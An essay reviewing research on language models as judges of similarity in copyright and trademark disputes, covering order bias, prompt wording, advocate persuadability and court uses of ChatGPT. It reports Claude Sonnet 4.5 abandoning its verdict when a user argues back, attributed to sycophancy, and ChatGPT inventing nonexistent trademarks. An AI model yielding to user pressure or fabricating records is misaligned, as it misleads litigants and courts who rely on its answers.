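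Order bias also depends on how close the two texts' human ratings are. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of the pairs that people had rated furthest apart, but for only 66% of the closest pairs. Brocai and Becker argue that researchers worry too much about verdicts that change with the order, because most of these changes occur when the two texts are nearly equal and so hardly affect a ranking of 200 texts. One small model, Gemma-3-4B, was consistent on only 22% of the pairs, but its ranking still correlated with the human one at 0.68.

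That is a good defense of models that rank things, but it does not help much in a lawsuit. Reyes and Cole need a decision about one pair, and the disputes that reach court tend to be close, so an error that hardly matters in a ranking could decide their case.

Swapping the order of two texts may change a model's verdict more often when the texts are long. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself after a swap on 78.7% of the pairs in one set of long texts. It is a small model from 2024, and a late-2026 model would probably do better, but it would be worth testing for this before using a model to compare two novels. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistency rates of 25% to 76% for three other small models, even though they were comparing ordinary chatbot answers.

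The problem of order remains when a model gives a score instead of picking a winner, because the possible scores are also listed in an order. PSALM, the system for comparing stories, has a model choose one of five levels of similarity. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) describes testing such scales by rotating the options so that each score appears equally often in each position.

### Reversing the order in legal cases

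Suttle and Lillis ran the order-swap test on their 15 appeals, with each side's arguments included. Reversing the parties changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. Eight of the 20 models or settings had a significant overall bias, three toward the first party and five toward the second.

To find out whether the order was responsible, Suttle and Lillis compared these figures with how often each model gave its usual answer when it saw no arguments. But that comparison understates how often two runs will differ. If a model gives its usual answer with probability c, two independent runs disagree with probability:

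chance that two runs disagree = 2 × c × (1 − c)

The table applies this formula to their averages. Because c varies between cases, the third column shows the highest rate of disagreement consistent with each average.

| Model and reasoning setting | Usual answer, no arguments | Two runs could disagree by chance | Verdict changed after swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 97% | up to 6% | 18% |
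| GPT-5.1, medium | 93% | up to 13% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 92% | up to 15% | 11% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88% | up to 21% | 35% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal | 72% | up to 40% | 58% |

Order seems to have affected Claude and the two small models. Variation between repeated trials might alone explain every change in Gemini's verdicts and most of the changes in GPT-5.1's. A model might give less consistent verdicts after reading two good arguments than after reading none, so Suttle and Lillis could settle the question by repeating the trials with the arguments in the same order.

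The simplest remedy is to run both orders and accept only consistent verdicts, which removes the bias toward a position. In the invented test, this would leave 80 decisions and 20 ties. The ties are useful information, but a court cannot leave a case undecided, so a rule for ties would decide a fifth of the cases. A claimant normally has the burden of proof. If every tie therefore counted as a failure to prove infringement, claimants would win 38 cases, compared with 44 or 52 when the model used only one order.

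*DIAL* (2026) describes two other remedies in use, correcting verdicts afterwards and retraining the judge. A correction can add an order term to the Bradley–Terry formula, which researchers also use to rank how distinctive names are:

probability that A wins when shown first = e^(score of A + order effect) ÷ (e^(score of A + order effect) + e^(score of B))

If A and B have equal scores and the order effect is 0.4, A wins 60% of the time when it comes first. A researcher can estimate this effect from many swapped pairs and remove it from the scores. *DIAL* does this for several models, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to bring the result closer to people's preferences. The correction works well for averages over many comparisons, but in a single close case it can only show that the verdict was uncertain.

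### Is Bramble like Otto, or Otto like Bramble?

In a similarity dispute, order can also change the question. People may find North Korea more like China than China is like North Korea. The psychologist Amos Tversky explained this in 1977 with what he called the contrast model, which *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (2026) contrasts with older theories that treated similarity as a distance. Distance is the same in both directions, but Tversky's measure need not be:

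similarity of a to b = θ × shared features − α × features only a has − β × features only b has

The Greek letters are weights. People usually focus on the subject of the comparison, a, so α, the weight on its own features, is larger than β. Suppose Otto and Bramble share six features, Otto has eight of his own because readers know him from a whole series, and Bramble has three. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, Bramble's similarity to Otto is 6 − 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 8 = 2.9. Otto's similarity to Bramble is 6 − 0.5 × 8 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The first score is about twice the second, even though the features are the same.

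Tversky and Itamar Gati tested this by asking two groups of people to rate 21 pairs of countries for similarity from 0 to 20, with the names in opposite orders. Ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first. Order can also affect how people compare relationships. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017), people gave an average rating of 6.10 when comparing "hairdresser: comb" with "pitcher: baseball", and 4.84 when the pairs were reversed.

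Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, repeated the country test with 96 combinations of eight models, four temperatures and three wordings of the question. They looked for combinations that showed a significant order effect in the same direction as in people, and in which the effect disappeared when the model saw both orders in one prompt. They counted nine. Significance tests at the 5% level would produce about five false positives in 96 tries, so this is weak evidence that the models shared the human asymmetry. The models, which included GPT-4 and several versions of Llama, are also old. No comparable test seems to exist for late-2026 models or for pairs of creative works.

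Copyright comparisons are directional, because infringement depends on how much of the earlier work's protected expression reappears in the later one. Suppose Cole had printed a twelve-line poem by Reyes in a 300-page anthology. The anthology would contain the whole poem, but the poem would contain almost none of the anthology, so a judge who gave the same answer in both directions would be wrong.

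An order-swap test for copyright must therefore keep the roles fixed. The prompt can show *Bramble* before *Otto*, as long as it still identifies the earlier book and the question is still what the later author took from it. Swapping the roles too would mix position bias with a real change in the question. The wording could also favor one party. Reyes is the better-known author, so if models shared the human asymmetry, "How similar is Cole's book to Reyes's?" would favor Reyes more than the reverse question would. Asking which elements of *Otto* reappear in *Bramble* avoids some of this bias and is closer to what European law now requires. It still doesn't determine which of those elements copyright protects.

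### How the question is worded

The largest controlled test of how wording affects models' legal judgments concerns insurance. American judges often interpret legal texts by asking how an ordinary English speaker would understand them, and at least one federal judge, Kevin Newsom, has asked chatbots for help. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this use of chatbots on 138 short scenarios about whether a policy covered a loss. In one, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source".

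The researchers asked about each scenario in nine ways. Some questions reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes" or swapped two multiple-choice options. Others asked whether the person was *not* covered, or whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. They tested GPT-4 and 14 openly available models, and recorded the probability of each answer as the model's first word. After allowing for the negatives, all nine answers should have meant the same thing, but they did in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

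Requiring nine matching answers is a strict test, and the questions include "do you disagree that John is not covered?", which would confuse many people. GPT-4 also did better than the headline result suggests, giving the same verdict on at least seven of the nine questions in 125 of the 138 scenarios. But a more ordinary change in wording also had a large effect on Llama-70B. Asking whether it agreed with "not covered" instead of "covered" shifted the share of scenarios it considered covered by 44 percentage points in one version of the model and 46 in another. Three of the smaller models gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios when asked the plain yes-or-no question.

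Purushothama and colleagues then compared the models with more than 1,300 Americans who had judged the same scenarios in an earlier study, about 30 people for each one. GPT-4 did best, and its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people said "covered". With the cutoff that best fit the human answers, it predicted the majority in 83% of scenarios. Always answering "covered" would have been right in 61%. GPT-4 was almost certain that the policy covered the sculptor's paint damage, but only 17% of people agreed. The people had answered only one version of the question, so the comparison can't show how much the nine wordings would have changed their answers.

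These models had to answer immediately, and most had received little training beyond predicting text and following instructions. In a follow-up that Purushothama and colleagues describe, Petersen and others collected new human judgments and tested GPT-5. With reasoning turned on, its answers were fairly stable when the wording changed, but they still did not match people's well. Better reasoning may therefore solve much of the wording problem without making a model a good substitute for ordinary readers.

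*Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a paper on contract interpretation, is more optimistic. It reports that models from different companies gave similar answers under different settings and prompts, and that people disagreed with one another much more than the models did. It also cites a study by the legal scholar Choi, in which GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the average human answer by 20 to 24 percentage points on questions about ordinary meaning. The paper calculates from Choi's data that a typical person missed it by 21 to 23 points.

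By that measure, each model did about as well as one person, which is impressive but not enough to replace a panel. If people's errors are independent, averaging twelve people's answers reduces a typical error of 22 points to about 22 ÷ √12, or 6 points. Averaging twelve models that tend to give the same answer would reduce the error much less, even though their agreement makes them look reliable.

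A single word can change a model's answer to a comparison question. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which the word "more", "less" or "equal" in logically equivalent math problems pushed models toward an answer containing that word. Asking "How much more alike are these books than two typical animal stories?" might have a similar effect, but nobody seems to have tested this.

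The remedy is to write several fair versions of the question in advance, ask all of them and report every answer. Otherwise a lawyer could try one wording after another and show the court only the one that produced the verdict they wanted. If the model gives the same verdict on every version, the wording probably didn't cause it. But the versions may all share an error, such as treating a single impression of similarity as the legal test.

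### Labels such as "AI-generated" and "accused copy"

No published study seems to have tested whether models judge the same two works differently with and without a label such as "AI-generated" or "accused copy". Experiments by Balganesh and colleagues and by Avery and colleagues showed that people react to such information, so models, which learn from text that people wrote, might too. But models might also have learned the legal rule that how someone made a picture does not affect how much they copied, so the effect needs to be tested.

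The existing human experiments would be easy to adapt for models. Researchers could show a model Avery and Schuster's pictures, attribute the second one to a freelance designer in half the runs and to an image generator in the rest, and ask separately about similarity and infringement. A third version with no attribution would show whether one label raised the score or the other lowered it. New pictures would be better, since a model may have been trained on the published results.

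Until someone does this, neutral labels are a sensible precaution. The prompt can call the books "Work 1, published first" and "Work 2", and leave out how hard Reyes worked and what Cole has admitted. Some of that background is relevant to whether Cole copied at all, so a lawyer could ask about copying in one prompt and about how much he took in another. Even with neutral labels, a model may recognize a famous painting, or notice the oddly shaped fingers that image generators used to produce.

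### Stronger and weaker advocates

Judges are supposed to listen to arguments, so it isn't necessarily a fault if an argument changes a model's verdict, but it is a fault if the better advocate wins regardless of the case. In work first released in April 2026, Suttle and Lillis measured how much the advocate mattered, using the same 15 split appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. None was chosen to test similarity.

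Four models acted as advocates: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, 1,200 in all. The researchers then drew one argument for each side at random, always from different advocates, and gave both to 20 models or settings acting as judges. Because every advocate appeared equally on both sides, each should have won about half the time if only the case mattered. The measure of persuadability is the distance from that half:

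persuadability = |wins by advocate 1 − wins by advocate 2| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, persuadability is 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25. Adding 0.5 gives the stronger advocate's share of wins, 0.75.

Every judge favored some advocates over others. In the pairings with the largest gap, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. When the judges were the larger models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, it won about 66% to 79% of the time. If similarity disputes worked the same way, a publisher that could pay for a better model to write its brief would have a large advantage over an illustrator using an older model.

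GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest persuadability score, 63%. But reversing the parties had changed its verdict 58% of the time, so it was probably too erratic to recognize the better argument. Suttle and Lillis checked this by giving each judge only an argument against the side it had originally favored. GPT-5-nano switched sides 82% of the time, compared with 7% to 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A low persuadability score is therefore evidence of independence only if the model also holds its position when it sees just the opposing argument.

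Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from its original verdict 11% to 18% of the time when it saw the facts and an opposing argument in a new prompt. That rose to 55% to 66% when it also saw its own earlier answer, followed by a user arguing the other side. GPT-5.1 became slightly less likely to change its verdict in that format. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's behavior to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. If a user argues with a chatbot until it finds infringement, the verdict may therefore reflect this tendency more than the books themselves. Putting both sides' arguments in a new prompt avoids this particular problem.

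### Good arguments or good style?

A judge that sides with the stronger advocate may be reaching a better decision if that advocate made a relevant point the other missed, but it is making a mistake if the advocate won with smoother prose. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate the two by having each advocate argue against a copy of itself, with only one copy given a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, with between 51% and 68% of the verdicts, although only one of those results was significant on its own. Legal content seems to matter, but it does not explain most of the difference between advocates.

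Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments and chose the one in each pair more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the models did. The models consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither graduate put them last, so the models may have been responding to something the graduates did not value. The graduates are a weak standard, however, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs (kappa 0.12).

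The number of arguments also affected some models' verdicts. Qwen3-8B with reasoning sided 59% of the time with the party that made more separate arguments, compared with 43% to 45% for Gemini 3 Pro. A lawyer who knew which model would decide the case could adjust the number of arguments in the brief to suit it.

One possible remedy is to make the two sides' arguments more equal before the judge sees them. Giving every advocate the summary of the real lawyers' arguments lowered average persuadability for 14 of the 20 judges, but the differences were small and none was statistically significant. A neutral model could also rewrite both briefs in the same style and at the same length, though this could remove the detail that made an argument good. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme did something similar when they told o1 to present both sides with equal strength, but they suspect the summaries may still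 have favored one side.

A more direct check is to swap the advocates. One model writes for Reyes and a weaker one for Cole, and then they change sides. If Reyes wins both times, the quality of her advocate probably didn't decide the case. If the stronger advocate wins both times, the judging model's verdict depends on which advocate each side has. Testing both advocate assignments with two orders, three wordings and five repeats would take 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 60 verdicts from each judging model. A split of 57 to 3 would be much more stable than 33 to 27, but the 60 verdicts would not be equivalent to those of 60 jurors, because they would all come from the same model.

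Even if the advocates were perfectly balanced, we wouldn't know how persuadable a judge should be. Suttle and Lillis say there is no correct number, and they did not give the same arguments to experienced lawyers or judges. Good advocates win more often in human courts too, so without a human comparison we can't tell whether a model that sides with the stronger advocate 70% of the time is easier to sway than the judge it would replace.

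## Is consistency what a holistic standard asks for?

A model that gave the same verdict on *Otto* and *Bramble* in all 60 runs of such a test would be more consistent than almost any human panel. That would make it a better judge only if the legal standard requires consistency. Everyone who applies a filing deadline should reach the same answer, but substantial similarity and likelihood of confusion leave room for judgment. Lawyers disagree about whether the resulting variation is a defect or part of how such standards work.

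### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more, but it had no detectable effect, while the rate at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character.

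In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and compared its decisions with those of the 31 judges. Unlike the judges, GPT-4o followed the precedent and sympathy did not affect its decisions, much like the law students in the same experiment. The researchers also asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it outright to consider sympathy, but it still treated sympathy as legally irrelevant.

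Posner and Saran think this makes GPT-4o the worse judge. Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, quotes their argument that human judges can depart from rules when following them would lead to bad outcomes. Posner and Saran add that GPT-4o decided like the students, so anyone who prefers it to the judges must also think students judge better than professionals. That inference is shaky, because students could be right about one appeal without being better judges in general. The judges' silence about the defendant also weakens the argument. A judge who openly departs from precedent out of mercy states a reason that a higher court can review, but these judges gave other reasons. Their sympathy therefore looks more like an irrelevant influence, such as a photographer's two months of labor, than a considered use of discretion.

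Claude wrote the first draft of Posner and Saran's own summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). The draft suggested that GPT-4o could be valuable where strict rules are desirable and emotion might cloud a person's judgment. Posner and Saran kept the sentence but added in brackets that they doubted there were many such cases.

### A car accident with a right answer

The second experiment used a problem from Klerman and Spamann (2022), *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, which gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed an invented car accident. Some judges were told that they sat in Wyoming, which has a rule that the law of the place where the accident happened applies. The others were told that they sat in South Dakota, which has a standard that the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute applies.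 That standard requires the judge to weigh several connections, including where the parties live.

The accident happened in one state and both parties lived in the other, so the rule and the standard led to different answers.

| Where the judge sits | Accident in Kansas, both parties from Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, both parties from Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
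| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

The judges reached the legally correct result 52% of the time. When Posner and Saran gave the problem to GPT-5, it was right 100% of the time under both the rule and the standard. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did.

With two possible answers, a score of 52% is about what guessing would produce, but the judges were not simply guessing. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, report that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to use the place of the accident instead. If all 61 had done that in both states, they would have been perfectly consistent with one another and right about half the time, so a low score for correctness does not measure inconsistency. The judges also showed some bias toward plaintiffs but none toward the more sympathetic party, so the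 two experiments' results conflict on whether sympathy sways judges. The first experiment had only about eight judges for each version of the case, and its large sympathy effect needs to be replicated.

Posner and Saran counted every departure from the law as an error. They acknowledge that a judge who departs from the expected answer under a standard may be using the discretion the standard gives. The word "error" is therefore most doubtful in the South Dakota half of the experiment, the half that most resembles a copyright case.

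Even that half is very different from a dispute over picture books. There were only two possible answers, the facts were undisputed, and the researchers could say in advance which answer the law favored. Nobody can write such an answer key for the jars on the rail and the herring on the step. Even if a model matched a court's verdict perfectly, that would only show that it predicts courts well.

In the experiment, GPT-5 kept to an unfamiliar test where many judges fell back on a simpler one. European judges who have compared overall impressions for years now have to stop, and the experiment suggests that a model with clear instructions might make that change more reliably than they do. Researchers would still have to test this, because the model would also have to decide which of Reyes's choices were creative.

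### What a steadier judge offers

Suppose 60 of 100 judges would find that Cole infringed. If two illustrators did what he did and were each assigned a judge at random, they would get opposite verdicts nearly half the time. A model that always gave the same verdict would treat them alike, and its verdicts would be more predictable. Cole's publisher could find out before printing whether the book was safe, and Reyes could learn whether a lawsuit was worth the cost. A model unaffected by sympathy might also be unaffected by how long Reyes worked or whether Cole used an image generator, although the sympathy experiments did not test either.

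But equal treatment requires everyone to use the same model. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems gave 158,388 pieces of advice on the classic question of whether someone should break a contract for a more profitable deal if they can fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 advised breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Two courts using these models would each be very consistent but would contradict each other in nearly every such case. A legal system could require everyone to use one model, but it would then be choosing that model's approach to contracts as well as its consistency.

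The prompt can matter as much as the model. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against justice in the individual case. When told to follow one of these, the models largely ignored the other, and asking them for reasons made little difference. Their verdicts also varied far less than people's did, but the person who wrote the prompt had already decided how to weigh law against justice.

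### What discretion is for

One argument for human variation is that these standards are supposed to bring in the community's judgment. The ordinary observer and the reasonably prudent consumer both represent the public, and jurors are actual members of it. Some jurors may read to children every night and know how freely picture books borrow from one another. Disagreement among jurors partly shows where the community draws the line, and a model that always gives the same answer omits that information.

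Discretion also lets a judge avoid a bad result that nobody foresaw. If a verdict for Reyes would in effect stop every other illustrator from drawing fireflies in jars, a judge can define her copyright more narrowly. But the same freedom lets another judge favor a famous author, and the loser may not be able to tell whether the judge was avoiding a bad result or showing favoritism. So this argument for discretion is much stronger when judges give their real reasons.

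The third argument is that law has to change. A model that followed Germany's 2022 Porsche decision would still compare overall impressions, a test the German judges dropped after a Swedish court asked the EU's highest court about it. When lower courts disagree, higher courts have a reason to reconsider the law, and lower courts would disagree less often if they all used the same model.

In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that in a close case he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." He also objected that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. The war-crimes experiment suggests the same is true of judges. His stronger argument is that a judge works under higher courts and answers to colleagues and critics. A legal system could also allow appeals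 from a model's verdict, but an appeal to the same model would be pointless.

### Ambiguity collapse

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) argues that a problem arises before the question of whether the verdict is right. The paper defines "ambiguity collapse" as a model picking one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the process by which people would normally argue about what the term means.

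They use this name for two kinds of uncertainty. The first arises when a term has several distinct meanings. "Substantially similar", for example, may refer either to evidence of copying or to the amount taken, and a prompt can fix that by specifying which is meant. The second arises when a term has a single meaning with unclear boundaries. However precisely the prompt defines "protected expression", the model must still decide whether four sentences and a plot are enough.

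An answer of just "infringing" then leaves out the other reasonable interpretations and makes a borderline case look clear. It can also present a value judgment as a finding of fact. Suppose a model clears Cole because it gives more weight to the freedom to retell stories than to an author's control over them. If it reports only that the books "are not substantially similar", Reyes cannot tell that this value judgment decided her case.

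Courts sometimes collapse ambiguity too, because they have to choose a winner, and an American jury can return a one-word verdict without reasons. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that people and institutions collapse ambiguity all the time, but they see three differences with models: one system may answer the same question for a great many people, users tend to treat its polished answer as final, and there is usually no named decision-maker or appeal. All three depend on how people use the model, so a court that published the prompt and allowed an appeal would avoid much of the problem. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often the harm occurs.

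Gur-Arieh and colleagues' point about agreement among models is harder to answer. They think that when models disagree about a contested principle, the disagreement may reflect several defensible positions, and that unanimous models could be worse because they would give the false impression that only one answer is reasonable. Engineers tend to treat such disagreement as noise and rewrite the principle until the models agree.

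In one system described for moderating online content, a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each case, and if the verdicts differ, the case goes to a person as borderline. A copyright office could do the same with several fair statements of the legal test. But the method relies on the model's verdicts varying somewhat with the wording. A model that gives the same answer to every paraphrase would send no cases to a person, even those that would split a jury evenly.

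### The dispute over "generative interpretation"

The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman proposed in 2024 that courts use language models to help interpret contracts, a method they called generative interpretation. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), reply that the method has a reliability gap, because small, irrelevant changes can reverse the answer, and an epistemic gap, because even a perfectly repeatable answer may measure the wrong thing. They compare this with surveying breakfast-cereal consumers about the surface temperature of the sun, which would be a bad method however carefully it was done.

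Their main example of unreliability is a prenuptial agreement under which the amount owed depended on how long the marriage had lasted when one spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the petition and filed again years later. Arbel and Hoffman asked an early OpenAI model which filing counted, and it gave the word "second" a probability of 94.72% and "first" 0.68%. Grimmelman and colleagues put the question to a later version of the model, which gave "first" more than twice the probability of "second". The answer also changed with the wording of the model's own sentence. "First" was twice as likely as "second" in "the ___ filing", but "second" was five times as likely as "first" in "the date of the ___ filing".

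These models are now very old, and later ones are much steadier when a question is repeated or reworded. That has narrowed the reliability gap, but consistency alone does not close the epistemic gap. Grimmelmann and colleagues point out that narrowing one gap can even widen the other. A court could get repeatable answers by always using one model, one prompt and one setting, but each arbitrary choice would make it harder to explain why the result measures what the contract means. Similarly, in a copyright case, if a prompt with the word "take" and one with "borrow" lead to different verdicts, banning the second prompt makes the verdicts uniform without showing that the first is right.

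They also object to judging an opinion by how persuasive it sounds. A human judge is supposed to reach an opinion by working through the evidence and the law, which is partly why the public accepts it. A model can write a convincing opinion without doing that work, so a convincing one is now weaker evidence of good reasoning.

Arbel and Hoffman present models as tools for courts and parties that cannot afford better evidence, not as the final authority, and say the method is "good enough" for many cases that now use more expensive ones. In *Generative Gap Filling* (August 2026), they answered the objection that nobody can check the models' answers because legal meaning has no accessible ground truth. They hid a term that the parties had negotiated in real contracts, and asked people and models to predict it from the rest of the document. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the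 rate expected by chance, while experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and the models 88%.

When the researchers changed other parts of a contract, the models' predictions moved in the direction the new language implied, so the models were not relying only on standard terms. But about two-thirds of their success came from general expectations about such deals. They were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal. When the parties had agreed on something unusual, the models were right about 60% of the time, which was still better than any human group.

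This is strong evidence that models can assist with questions that have a hidden but real answer, as some questions in similarity disputes do. To test judgments about copying in fact, researchers could commission fifty illustrators to draw a lighthouse rescue, show *Otto* to half of them first, and ask a model which half had seen it. Researchers can also ask buyers who they think publishes Harbour Light Tales. But the question of how much of Reyes's expression is too much to take has no hidden answer. The drop to 60% on unusual terms is a further reason for caution, because copyright disputes often concern what makes a work unlike others of its kind.

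### Reporting a split instead of a verdict

One possible compromise is for the model to forecast how a panel of jurors would split. It might predict that 58 of 100 jurors would find infringement, mostly because of the jars and the herring, and that 42 would find none, mostly because the art and the animals differ. A judge would learn that the case is close and why, but would still have to decide it.

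*Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) describes similar work by legal scholars on the puzzle of what counts as a "vehicle" in a park. A model estimated what percentage of the public would call a bus, a bicycle or an ambulance a vehicle, and its estimates correlated significantly with the answers of 2,800 English speakers. Pruss and Allen object that even a perfect forecast would not make a ruling legitimate, because deciding what a law covers is a value judgment, and polling the public is not how a democracy makes law. This objection is weaker for trademarks, where the legal test depends on what buyers think, than for copyright, where no court has said what percentage of observers must see substantial similarity.

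A forecast of this kind must be an explicit estimate about people. The 94.72% in the prenuptial case was only the probability of the next word in one sentence, so it shouldn't be read as 95 people out of 100. Models may also be poor at forecasting people who decide differently from them. Sympathy still had no effect on GPT-4o's answers when Posner and Saran asked it to predict a panel of judges. Katz and Zamir found that asking models for a prediction made them somewhat less rigid, but still much more rigid than people. A forecast from such a model could easily be too lopsided.

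A low average error would not be enough to show that the forecasts are good. In an invented example with four disputes, one program always forecasts an even split, while a model ranks the disputes correctly but exaggerates the differences between them. The program could have the lower average error even though it gives every dispute the same forecast.

| Dispute | Panel finding infringement | Always 50% | Model |
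|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| B | 45% | 50% | 35% |
| C | 55% | 50% | 65% |
| D | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Average error | | 7.5 points | 15 points |

The program that uses no information about the disputes has half the model's error. Researchers should therefore also check whether the model's forecasts rise and fall with the panels' answers, and whether about 60% of people find infringement in the disputes for which the model forecasts 60%. If the model exaggerates systematically, they can correct its forecasts using one set of disputes and test the correction on another.

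The panels would have to be large. If 100 people split evenly on a dispute, the 95% confidence interval is about 10 percentage points either way, which is wider than the average error of the program that knows nothing. With 400 people, it is about 5 points. As with simulated consumers, researchers would need a second human panel and new disputes. Some of the people should also deliberate in groups, since jurors discuss a case before they vote and a survey of individuals omits that discussion.

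An accurate forecast would also reproduce any bias that jurors have against AI-made pictures. A court could ask for one forecast that mentions the use of an image generator and one that doesn't. A large gap between the two would be a warning to the judge that something legally irrelevant was affecting the result.

Judges might also treat 58 out of 100 as a verdict for Reyes, which would restore the single answer the split was meant to replace. An experiment could give some judges only the case file, others the file with a model's verdict, and the rest the file with a forecast split and the reasons on each side. If the forecast helps, the third group should address the strongest argument against their own decision more often than the other groups do, without simply siding with the larger number.

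## What happens when model verdicts enter real disputes?

Models already do some of the work around similarity disputes. Companies sell software that searches for conflicting trademarks, parties have put chatbot answers before tribunals, and a few judges have asked chatbots what a word means. Officially, people still make the decisions. In April 2026, the International Trademark Association knew of no trademark office with a fully integrated AI system for analyzing likelihood of confusion (*Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Likelihood of Confusion Analysis*, 2026).

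### Trademark offices and search tools

The consulting firm FTI prepared the report for INTA, whose members are mainly brand owners and trademark professionals. It explores AI methods alongside the thirteen DuPont factors and treats AI as an assistant to the examiner. In its press release, INTA (2026) says such tools could compare the appearance, sound and meaning of marks. It also lists risks, including biased training data, opaque outputs, over-reliance and model drift (a loss of accuracy as the data or the market changes).

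An office that built such a system would have to decide how to weigh the factors. INTA describes a sliding scale on which no factor outweighs any other, but Reichert found that two factors predict almost every decision of the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board. A model that gave substantial weight to all thirteen factors might follow INTA's description and still produce different results from the Board's.

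Applicants may use AI much earlier, when they check whether a name is free. Katyal and Kesari (2020), in *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence, and the Role of the Private Sector*, compared the USPTO's search system with four private ones: Corsearch, Markify, Trademarkia and TrademarkNow. Private search engines generally aim to give a fuller list of possible conflicts and to recommend whether to apply. Markify paid for the research, though Katyal and Kesari say the company did not influence the results.

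A trademark search tool can summarize its advice as a risk score. That score should be checked against actual outcomes, as should a forecast of how jurors would split. Buyers should also ask which outcome the score predicts, because an examiner's refusal, a competitor's opposition and a lawsuit are different events with different costs.

General chatbots used to be much worse at this. For INTA's *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT as a Trademark Practice Tool* (2023), lawyers asked ChatGPT to check the name of an invented toy, the Etch Board, in Canada, Austria, Nigeria and the EU. It had no access to current registers and produced no usable results. For Austria, it listed example trademarks that did not exist. A late-2026 model connected to a register should avoid that failure, but it will still miss any conflicting mark that isn't in the register.

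### ChatGPT for the defense

Two trademark decisions show what tribunals have done when a party relied on ChatGPT. The Benelux trademark office (BOIP) lists "Chat GPT (OpenAI)" as the defendant's representative in *Beslissing inzake oppositie N° 2019397* (2024). The defendant had applied to register ARTPENGUIN, with a picture of a penguin in a triangle, for stationery and artists' supplies. Penguin Books opposed the application based on five earlier trademarks.

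ChatGPT's defense described the bird in Penguin's logo as classic, with a clear facial expression and a round background, and the bird in the new logo as modern, with stylized wings and no expression. It argued that the two brands would therefore appeal to different buyers. On sound, it compared "Artpenguin" with "Penguin Books", although none of the five trademarks contained the word "Books". The examiner remarked, "That prompt could be better" (translated in Gevers, 2025, *Chat GPT Acts as Legal Representative in Trademark Opposition*).

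The defense also left out half of the legal test by not responding to Penguin's argument that the goods were identical or similar. The office considers only what the parties raise, so it treated the point as conceded. This probably made little difference, because both lists of goods included brushes, pencils and artists' materials. But in another case the same omission could decide the result, and someone without a lawyer might not notice it in a well-written brief.

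The examiner found the marks identical in meaning, very similar in sound and somewhat similar in appearance. ChatGPT's visual argument therefore had some basis, but the examiner thought buyers would pay more attention to the word than to the picture. Penguin won, and BOIP's *Opposition number 2019397* lists the decision as definitive.

### ChatGPT as a witness

In *Christian Louboutin SAS & Anr. versus M/S The Shoe Boutique* (Delhi High Court, 2023), Louboutin accused an Indian company of copying its red soles and spiked designs. Louboutin's lawyer offered a ChatGPT answer as evidence of the brand's reputation. Justice Prathiba M. Singh asked ChatGPT two different questions herself, reproduced the answers in the judgment, and concluded that the tool could not be the basis for deciding legal or factual issues in court.

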